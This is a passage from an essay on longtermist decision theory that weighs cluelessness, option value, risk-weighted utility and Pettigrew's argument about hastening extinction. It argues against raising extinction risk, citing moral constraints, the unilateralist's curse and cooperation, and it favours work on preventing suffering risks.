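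In *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni argues from three premises that impartial altruism gives us no justified preferences. The first is that to prefer one action on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. The second is that we have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. The third is that our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions. He thinks honesty, compassion and other values can still guide us.

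One common reply is that unknown consequences cancel out, because they are as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new danger should change what we expect of the dangers we haven't discovered, which breaks the symmetry. Arepo, commenting on *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, objected that this is ordinary learning, and that we should update on what we find and keep treating the expected value of the remaining unknown consequences as zero. That works only if the discovery is no evidence about those remaining consequences. For example, if the last five surprises were all bad, a sensible person would expect the sixth to be bad too.

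Another objection is that someone with incomparable options can make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. A donor might swap a grant for shifting for a grant for asteroid surveys, and then swap that for a slightly smaller grant for shifting. Maximality permits each swap, but the donor ends up with less than they started with. DiGiovanni replies that the objection assumes people should choose without regard to their past choices, which he finds much less plausible than his own premises. A donor who remembers the first grant can refuse the second swap.

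Richard Ngo's objection is harder to answer. He points out that ordinary decisions also have consequences nobody can list, yet we aren't clueless about whether to see a doctor. DiGiovanni says that in ordinary cases we either understand what produces the result or have a record of success, but for the far future we have neither. This difference is real, but it is a matter of degree. We understand asteroid impacts very well and the politics of the next century poorly, so it would be surprising if projects in both areas were equally hopeless to assess. DiGiovanni's argument seems strong against confident claims about complicated projects, but weaker as a claim about every pair of actions.

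What a donor should do next depends on which part of the argument they reject. DiGiovanni suggests that someone who thinks they may ignore consequences they are clueless about should arguably favour causes that help people soon. Someone who thinks we should always form a best guess has to include strange and remote considerations in that guess. Someone who rejects both of these views but thinks a few cautious options are still justified, such as saving money until things are clearer, should take those options.

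### When ignorance means zero

DiGiovanni's donor has no single figure for K. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, considers a donor whose ignorance leads to a figure of zero. In the strong form of what Kruus calls axiological cluelessness, we know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad, so we should treat the two as equally likely. In the weak form, we know something, but so little that our decisions should take our ignorance into account.

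Kruus's evidence comes from forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of political and economic experts, the accuracy of their forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. Some demographers think nobody should forecast populations more than about 30 years ahead. Arguments for the great value of survival depend on the assumption that people will have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

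These results are a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but they don't show that good and bad futures are equally likely. Kruus bases that conclusion on a further claim, that every utopia has an equally plausible dystopian counterpart. Anyone who expects more people to pursue happiness than misery will reject that claim, and they don't need a detailed forecast to do so.

If the strong form is right, extinction is bad only because it kills the people alive at the time. Kruus applies this to a $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems, which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie expected to remove 1% of this century's existential risk from biological catastrophes. They assumed such a catastrophe would mean losing 10¹⁶ life-years, and Kruus points out that this treats all those life-years as good. On that assumption, five of their six cost estimates are below $100 per life-year,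 which is roughly what the best global health charities cost according to the evaluator GiveWell.

Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, with 50 years each, reduces the loss to 4 × 10¹¹ life-years. The cost per life-year should therefore rise 25,000-fold, to between about $3,100 and $39 million. That is worse than GiveWell's charities on all six estimates. Kruus's table gives between about $32 and $395,000, with one estimate still better than the charities. Those figures are 99 times too low. They match a calculation that multiplies by 0.99, the share of the risk that remains, instead of 0.01, the share the programme removes.

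The mistake matters more for the weak form. Kruus finds that the programme beats the charities on four of the six estimates even if the chance that the life-years saved are mostly good is only 50.1%, and concludes that the case for survival work is quite robust. But the fourth-cheapest estimate is $31 when all the life-years are good, and it stays below $100 only if good life-years exceed bad ones by about 31% of the total. That requires a p of about 66% if every future is wholly good or wholly bad, and about 81% if good and bad lives are mixed as Kruus's model assumes. Both figures are within the range of 40% to 90%, so the donor doesn't know whether the programme beats the charities.

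The comparison depends heavily on the size of the future. With 10¹⁸ life-years at stake instead of 10¹⁶, and futures that are wholly good or bad, p only has to be about 50.2%. Kruus notes that David Thorstad has challenged the original estimates as too favourable, and that the model leaves out effects on animals. Even strong ignorance does not affect the value of preventing s-risks, because that work improves the future instead of prolonging it. But Kruus doubts that such work is as tractable as helping people now.

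### Leaving the choice to survivors

Survival has option value because people who survive will know more than we do and may be able to stop a future that is going badly. If civilisation ends now, nobody will have that choice.

Suppose the future would be worth +1 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6, so K is −0.2. If survivors ended a bad future, or raised its value to zero, one time in three, the chance of a bad future would fall to 0.4 and K would be zero. If they did so half the time, K would be +0.1.

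The required success rate is higher if survivors act late or make mistakes. If half the harm has already happened when they intervene, they must succeed about 67% of the time. If they also wrongly end a tenth of the good futures, they must succeed 80% of the time. If a bad future is ten times as bad as a good one is good, even survivors who act promptly and make no mistakes must succeed about 93% of the time.

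Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this value is small. To stop a bad future for moral reasons, survivors would need good values, an accurate idea of what was coming, and the willingness to give up what they stood to gain. They would also have to coordinate well enough to keep any group from settling space. People who could do all this would probably have created a fairly good future anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not choose to prevent it.

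In an example with invented numbers, future agents are equally likely to be good or indifferent, and the morality we would accept after careful reflection is equally likely to focus on preventing suffering or to value happiness as well.

| Correct moral view | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on preventing suffering | −100 | −10 |
| Values happiness too | −5 | +100 |

The average is −3.75. Good agents who learned that suffering mattered most would hold back from settling space, which changes the −10 to zero and raises the average to −1.25. The −100 remains because indifferent agents never hold back for this reason.

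*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post, makes the same objection, that a world whose inhabitants could reflect and coordinate is unlikely to be so dystopian. One commenter added that people can reflect carefully and still want terrible things, such as harsh retribution.

The best reply is that even a small option value can change the sign of K. In a separate model by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, the future's value has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and +0.9, and option value adds 0.07. That would be enough to make survival worthwhile for a donor whose K was otherwise −0.05. Option value is also larger when the donor's doubts are mainly moral. Someone who expects kind and thoughtful descendants, but doesn't know how much suffering should count against happiness, has good reason to let those descendants decide. Lukas Gloor, quoted in the forum post, rejects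 the strong version of the argument but still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important. He notes that even after long reflection, some suffering will be left to prevent, and new discoveries may change people's views about how to prevent it.

K already includes option value. If the donor's estimate of p assumes that later generations will correct some of their mistakes, adding 0.07 for option value counts those corrections twice.

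### What learning more is worth

Information helps only if it could change the donor's choice. In the earlier case where survival work buys five times as many points as shifting, suppose p is equally likely to be 40% or 90%. Survival work then gains 0.015 per unit of effort on average, and shifting gains 0.016, so the donor should choose shifting. If a study could reveal p first, the donor would choose survival work at 90% and shifting at 40%, for an average gain of 0.028. That study would be worth up to about 43% of the budget, or up to about 22% if it gave the right answer only 70% of the time.

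If p were known to be 65%, the average gains would be the same, but there would be nothing to learn. The study would also be worthless if survival work gained only as many points as shifting, because shifting would then be better at either value of p.

DiGiovanni questions whether the donor has reason to think further before choosing. Suppose the donor will fund asteroid surveys by default, but further thought would lead to shifting. Under maximality, neither option is better than the other, so the donor has no reason to think further rather than carry on. He grants that this picture is oversimplified. The argument applies when further thought would lead to the same choice whatever the facts are. A study that reveals p would lead the donor to fund surveys when they are better and to shift when they aren't, so apart from its cost, it never does worse than the default here.

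### What to learn first and what to do meanwhile

A donor whose range for p includes p* can take the questions in this order:

1. Estimate how many points of survival and of p the money would buy. If a(p − p*) is below cs even at the top of the range for p, shifting is better than survival work and the donor can stop trying to narrow p.
2. Check that the shifting project really raises p. Find out what happened when people tried something similar, and ask its critics how it could backfire. If c might be negative, the first step hasn't settled anything.
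3. If the choice still depends on p, look for evidence that could move it across the threshold. In the example the threshold is 66%, not 50%. Narrowing the range to between 55% and 75% would prove that survival is worth having but leave the donor undecided, whereas narrowing it to between 70% and 90% would settle the choice.

The donor doesn't have to wait for all the answers. Splitting the money evenly in the example gains between 0.003 and 0.028, so it does some good at every value of p. It also never does more than 0.013 worse than the better of the two policies, while putting everything into one of them could do 0.024 or 0.026 worse. Maximality doesn't require the split, but it is a reasonable way to limit the cost of being wrong. (Some people also prefer known odds to unknown ones. This is called ambiguity aversion, and Mogensen leaves open how it bears on the value of survival.)

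Better vaccines and protective equipment are worth funding whatever K turns out to be, because they save lives now. Projects that keep political decisions reversible are also attractive, because they make it more likely that survivors can correct a bad future. Like any other attempt at shifting, these projects need to be checked for ways they could backfire.

Saving the rest of the money makes sense while a study that could change the choice is under way. But saved money can't prevent a catastrophe in the meantime, and the donor's values may change. It is therefore best to set a date for the decision and fund the split if the study hasn't settled the matter by then.

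## When the calculation favours a higher risk of extinction

If K is negative, a higher chance of extinction raises the expected value of the future. It doesn't follow that raising the risk is the best use of anyone's effort, let alone that anyone should do it. An objection can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

A donor can reach this result in two ways. They may think that p is below p*, either because they expect most surviving futures to be bad or because they give suffering a great deal of extra weight. Or they may think that survival is good on average, but be so averse to risk that they would still rather not risk a bad future.

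Michael Da Silva argues for a milder conclusion, that extinction isn't necessarily bad on most plausible consequentialist views (views that judge acts by their results), because large enough gains to the present generation could make up for the loss of later generations. But if K is positive and anywhere near as large as longtermists think, no realistic gain to 8 billion people would be large enough.

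### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The argument from risk comes from Pettigrew (2022), *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* He imagines Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 50 species to 49, yet choosing the certain 49 seems sensible.

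The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for Sheila's choice. In this theory, a gamble's value is the value of its worst outcome plus a weighted amount for each step up to the next better outcome. The weighted amount is the improvement at that step multiplied by r(q), where q is the probability of getting that better outcome or one above it. The function r rises from 0 when q is 0 to 1 when q is 1, and its shape represents a person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the total is ordinary expected value. If r(q) = q², Sheila's gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25.

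Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the theory in this step-by-step form. For a bad future, extinction and a good future, it gives

−b + r(P(at least 0)) × b + r(P(g)) × g

Here P(g) is sp, the chance of a good future, and P(at least 0) is 1 − s(1 − p), the chance of avoiding a bad one. If r(q) = q², g = b = 1, s = 0.8 and p = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Raising s by one percentage point adds half a percentage point to the chance of a good future and half a percentage point to the chance of a bad one. These changes would cancel out in an expected value calculation. But q² is steeper at 0.6 than at 0.4, so the added chance of a bad future subtracts about 0.006, while the added chance of a good one adds only about 0.004.

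Survival work now breaks even when p is about 0.59 instead of 0.50. At that level good futures are about 1.4 times as likely as bad ones, which just makes up for the extra weight on the bad ones. The break-even level depends on s:

| s | Break-even p for a small change in survival |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

When survival is nearly certain, the probability of avoiding a bad future is almost equal to the probability of getting a good one. The function r is then equally steep at both probabilities, so risk aversion makes no difference to the value of a small change.

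A small increase in the chance of survival can be an improvement even when certain extinction would be better still. With p = 0.65 and s = 0.8, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 0.002, but the whole prospect is worth −0.21, which is below the value of certain extinction, zero. This can't happen with expected value, because each percentage point of survival is worth the same. Since a donor can only make small changes, the gain of 0.002 is the figure that matters. Still, it is odd for a theory to recommend work on survival while ranking certain extinction above the current prospect.

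### Pettigrew's model

Pettigrew considers four futures. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. In each of the two extreme futures, 10 billion people are alive at any one time for a billion years.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

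The donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. One lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other raises it by the same amount by bringing about a peaceful, painless end. The probabilities of the other outcomes change in proportion. In expectation, lowering the risk gains about a billion units. But if r(q) = qᵏ and k is above 1.5, the ranking reverses and raising the risk is best. A k of 1.5 represents only moderate caution, since Sheila would then value an even chance of 100 species as much as a certain 35 or so.

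The reversal happens because the happy future is so unlikely. It is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but r is almost flat near zero, so a small increase in its probability counts for very little. At k = 1.4, a small change in the probability of the happy future already counts for only a hundredth as much as an equal change in the probability of the miserable one, which cancels the advantage of being 100 times as likely.

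Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the starting risk of extinction. It also holds under some changes in what counts as valuable. For example, art, science and other achievements might add value to the happy future that misery can't match. At k = 1.5, they reverse the result only if they make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. At k = 1.6, even making it 8 times as good isn't enough.

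The value assigned to the middling future is a much weaker point in the calculation. Pettigrew sets it at the equivalent of one decade in which 10 billion people live extremely well. If it is worth about seven such decades instead, and his other numbers stay the same, lowering extinction risk comes out ahead at k = 1.5. If it is worth slightly more than a century, lowering the risk comes out ahead even for someone who values an even chance of a prize at a sixth of the prize, which is near the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable caution.

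A billion years of life would contain as much value as a century of bliss if the average year were only a ten-millionth as good as a blissful one. So the model favours extinction only if the most likely future is almost exactly neutral or worse. If that future were slightly bad, the model would favour extinction even without risk aversion. A donor who expects ordinary life to be even a little worth living, and to continue for a very long time, can reject Pettigrew's conclusion while keeping his decision theory.

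### Whose attitude to risk counts

The argument so far applies only to people who are averse to risk, but Pettigrew has a second one that is meant to apply to everyone. Imagine a mountaineer who is roped to the rest of her group and has to decide, without consulting them, whether to go on. If she falls, they all get badly hurt. She knows that five of the eight would carry on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice might harm people we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people dislike risk, and future people probably will too, so even a donor who is comfortable with risk should choose cautiously on their behalf.

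Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer the simpler explanation that people shouldn't expose others to serious risks without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who agrees to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is in general. They add that our choices affect what attitudes future people will have. For example, parents might be choosing between a suburb, where their child would grow up cautious, and a city, where a different child would grow up bold. Either child has an even chance of a happy or an unhappy life, but life in the suburb is slightly better in both cases. If the parents judge each gamble by the attitude of the child who would face it, they should choose the city, because only the bold child would like the odds. That is absurd, because the odds are the same in the city and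 life there is slightly worse whether the child is happy or unhappy.

Mogensen objects that respecting people's attitudes to risk should mean asking how good a gamble is for each person by their own standards. That question has no answer for people who exist in only some of the outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in the others. Pettigrew avoids this problem by combining everyone's attitudes into one and applying it to total welfare. But Mogensen shows that this method can permit a choice that every affected person would reject, which conflicts with the aim of respecting their attitudes. These objections defeat the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people, but they don't affect a donor whose caution reflects their own attitude to risk.

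Pettigrew doesn't tell anyone to act on the result. He expects many readers to take it as a *reductio*, an argument that a set of premises must contain a mistake because they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. The mistake might be in how longtermists measure value, or in judging acts only by their results. On what follows overall, he writes, "I confess, I don't know." He hopes readers will think harder about how risk should affect moral decisions, rather than redirect their donations or abandon effective altruism.

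### Improving the future instead

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that someone who fears a miserable future could try to prevent the misery. For any given cut in the chance of a miserable future, it is better to replace that future with a happy or middling one than with extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk.

Suppose s = 0.8, p = 0.4 and g = b = 1. Raising extinction risk enough to cut the overall probability of a bad future by one percentage point also cuts that of a good future by two-thirds of a point, for a net gain of about 0.003. Turning that point of bad futures into good ones gains 0.02. As calculated earlier, raising p by a point gains eight times as much as raising x by a point. If r(q) = q², it still gains more than three times as much.

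Pettigrew also considers a survival charity that both lowers extinction risk and spends money on making surviving futures better. He replies that the extinction charity could do the same. At k = 1.5, adding this work quickly makes the survival charity the better choice, but at k = 2 the extinction charity remains better even when the work greatly improves the odds of a good future. This comparison leaves out a charity that spends everything on making surviving futures better, which is the option Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have in mind.

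Their reply depends on how tractable shifting is. If a donor could not raise p, raising x would still be better than doing nothing whenever K was negative. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that any realistic attempt to make extinction more likely would make life worse in the worlds that survived it. In the example, raising x by a point gains only 0.002, which a fall in p of an eighth of a point would cancel. So the attempt could easily do harm even by the pessimist's standards.

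This argument refutes the claim that raising extinction risk is the best policy for anyone with a workable way of shifting. It doesn't show that survival is better than extinction, so a donor could accept every step and still believe K is negative.

### Acting on an uncertain estimate

If good and bad futures are equally large, the break-even point falls within the earlier range for p, which was about 40% to 75% with equal weights. A donor with those views therefore can't be confident that K is negative. A mistake would also be permanent, because nobody could undo extinction.

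Uncertainty alone doesn't favour survival, so this reply is only as strong as the option value of survival, which may be small.

It is also weaker for someone who uses risk-weighted utility. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine our planet and one other. There is a 70% chance that all civilisations become utopias, worth 100 per planet, and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias, worth −100 per planet. With r(q) = q², this gamble isn't worth taking on any planet. Humanity can end now, or wait to see whether a new technology, which has an even chance of working, lets it stop civilisation from arising on the other planet. Either way, our planet ends up empty and adds nothing to the total.

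Ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting ought to look better to someone who thinks the gamble on the other planet is unacceptable. Waiting scores lower because the chance of stopping the other civilisation adds a neutral outcome in the middle, which takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a serious reason to reject the theory. It at least makes the theory a poor guide to an irreversible choice, because the theory can penalise keeping a useful option open.

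The number of people making such estimates is another reason for restraint. Suppose K is really positive, and 100 people estimate it independently, each with a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is negative. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is over 99%. If all of them felt free to act on their own estimates, the most mistaken person would be choosing for everyone. (Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.)

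The difficulty of estimating K would rule out acting on the estimate even if killing people raised no further moral problem. It doesn't refute the conclusion, because whether K is negative doesn't depend on how hard it is to estimate.

### The claims of people alive now

Setting the value of extinction at about zero leaves out the deaths of everyone alive when it happens. But at 50 years each, they would lose 400 billion life-years, far fewer than the 10¹⁹ in Pettigrew's long futures. So simply adding these losses to the total will rarely change its sign.

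Living people also have projects and attachments that depend on others coming after them. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons to prolong the species come from these personal ties. He expects the impartial reasons eventually to favour an earlier end, which would leave our descendants with a difficult and possibly tragic conflict between the two. The ties are widespread. *How important is the end of humanity?*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports six studies with 2,541 participants in the United States and China. It found that people regard preventing extinction as a global priority that deserves much more money and effort.

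Pettigrew answers that people want humanity to continue in a good way, not to continue however badly things go. He says the same about past generations, who made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would go on. This is a fair reply to an argument from people's wishes about the distant future, but a person's claim not to be killed doesn't depend on how the next billion years will go.

Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, even though more people would live. Such a moral constraint rules out an option before anyone compares expected values. Pettigrew allows for constraints like this when he discusses what we owe to past generations, but he doesn't consider one against killing the living.

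High stakes can determine how someone should spend their money without making it permissible for them to kill. As Pettigrew notes, Greaves and MacAskill argue that the expected benefits of longtermist work are so large that even people who reject consequentialism should prioritise it. Someone might reply that stakes this high also override moral constraints. But Greaves and MacAskill are discussing which good causes to fund, and a donor who chooses one charity over another violates nobody's rights.

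Some people who accept constraints think these can be overridden when enough is at stake, so that it might be right to kill one person to save a million. But in the usual examples, the million will certainly die otherwise, and there is no other way to save them. Here, the harm is uncertain and there are other ways to prevent it. If a small chance of a vast harm were enough to override a constraint, anyone could justify killing anyone else by imagining a large enough disaster.

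Moral constraints forbid actions without showing that the calculation is wrong. A constraint against killing would not rule out an end to humanity that everyone freely chose, though Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this could ever happen, since every person would have to agree. It also does not require anyone to pay for asteroid surveys. A forum essay, *when has the world ever been net positive*, rejects killing people to prevent future suffering but asks whether we should refrain from preventing extinction. Leaving the risk of extinction as it is would be much easier to defend than killing, though it would mean giving up the lives that work to prevent extinction saves today.

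### Moral uncertainty and cooperation

A donor who concludes that K is negative may have the wrong moral theory. Averaging K over several theories gives only limited protection against this error. Suppose p is 75%, and the donor is 90% confident that good and bad futures of equal size count equally, which makes K 0.5. They give a 10% chance to a view on which a bad future is 99 times as bad as a good one is good, which makes K −24. The average is −1.95, so a view the donor thinks is probably wrong makes the average negative. Averaging also requires both theories to measure value in the same units, and nobody knows how to check whether they do.

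Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics focused on preventing suffering, suggests instead that people who are unsure between moral views should mostly support projects that are valuable on all of them. They should rarely support a project that does great harm by one view's standards unless it does much more good by another's. Shifting does well on this test. Raising extinction risk does very badly, because extinction would destroy nearly everything that many other people care about.

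Cooperation also gives better results for everyone involved. Take an optimist who thinks p is 90% and a pessimist who thinks it is 40%, with s = 0.8 and g = b = 1. If one lowers extinction risk by a percentage point and the other raises it by a point, their efforts cancel out. If each instead spends the same effort raising p by a point, together they gain about 0.032 by both their standards.

Disagreements about facts cause the same problem as disagreements about values. Gloor imagines two altruists who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is hopeful about the future, while the other has become pessimistic after reading new arguments, and they can't settle their disagreement by talking. Gloor thinks it would clearly be a mistake for either to start sabotaging the other's work. If they did, allies could become enemies whenever one of them changed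 their mind about the evidence.

Cooperation gives the pessimist a reason not to act, but it doesn't make K positive. That reason also depends on other people having different views, although anyone who could affect the risk of human extinction would live among such people.

### What suffering-focused authors recommend

Gloor accepts much of the pessimist's case. He thinks extinction would greatly reduce the chance of vast suffering in space. He also tentatively thinks that, for someone mainly concerned with suffering, preventing the catastrophes people usually worry about, apart from those caused by AI, may do slightly more harm than good. But he says that people with this concern should not increase extinction risk and should look for more cooperative ways to reduce suffering.

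One of Gloor's reasons is that civilisation would probably recover from a global catastrophe, so space settlement would only be delayed. He puts the chance of this at roughly 80% to 90%, and thinks it more likely than not that the rebuilt society would be worse. If the chance of recovery is 85%, a rebuilt civilisation would only have to be about 18% more likely to cause vast suffering for the overall danger to be as high as before. Gloor doesn't think this fully offsets the suffering avoided if civilisation never recovers, but it makes the supposed benefit of a catastrophe small and uncertain. He also holds that morality includes both concern for suffering and respect for other people's goals, and nearly everyone has goals that extinction would thwart.

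Gloor recommends working directly on s-risks. In one of his examples, 10% of futures continue much like the present, with all suffering confined to Earth, and another 10% contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Reducing the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point prevents far more suffering than turning every Earth-bound future into a paradise. Gloor therefore favours work on preventing the worst failures of advanced AI, such as designing systems so that their failures are less likely to cause suffering. Brian Tomasik also chooses shifting over raising x, because he prefers to spread better values.

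This kind of work can also help people who don't share the ethics behind it. Gloor describes a huge civilisation in which 99% of people are very well off and 1% suffer terribly. Someone who cared only about suffering might prefer it had never existed, while an optimist would be glad it did. But both would want to end the suffering of the 1%, and could work on that together without putting the other 99% at risk.
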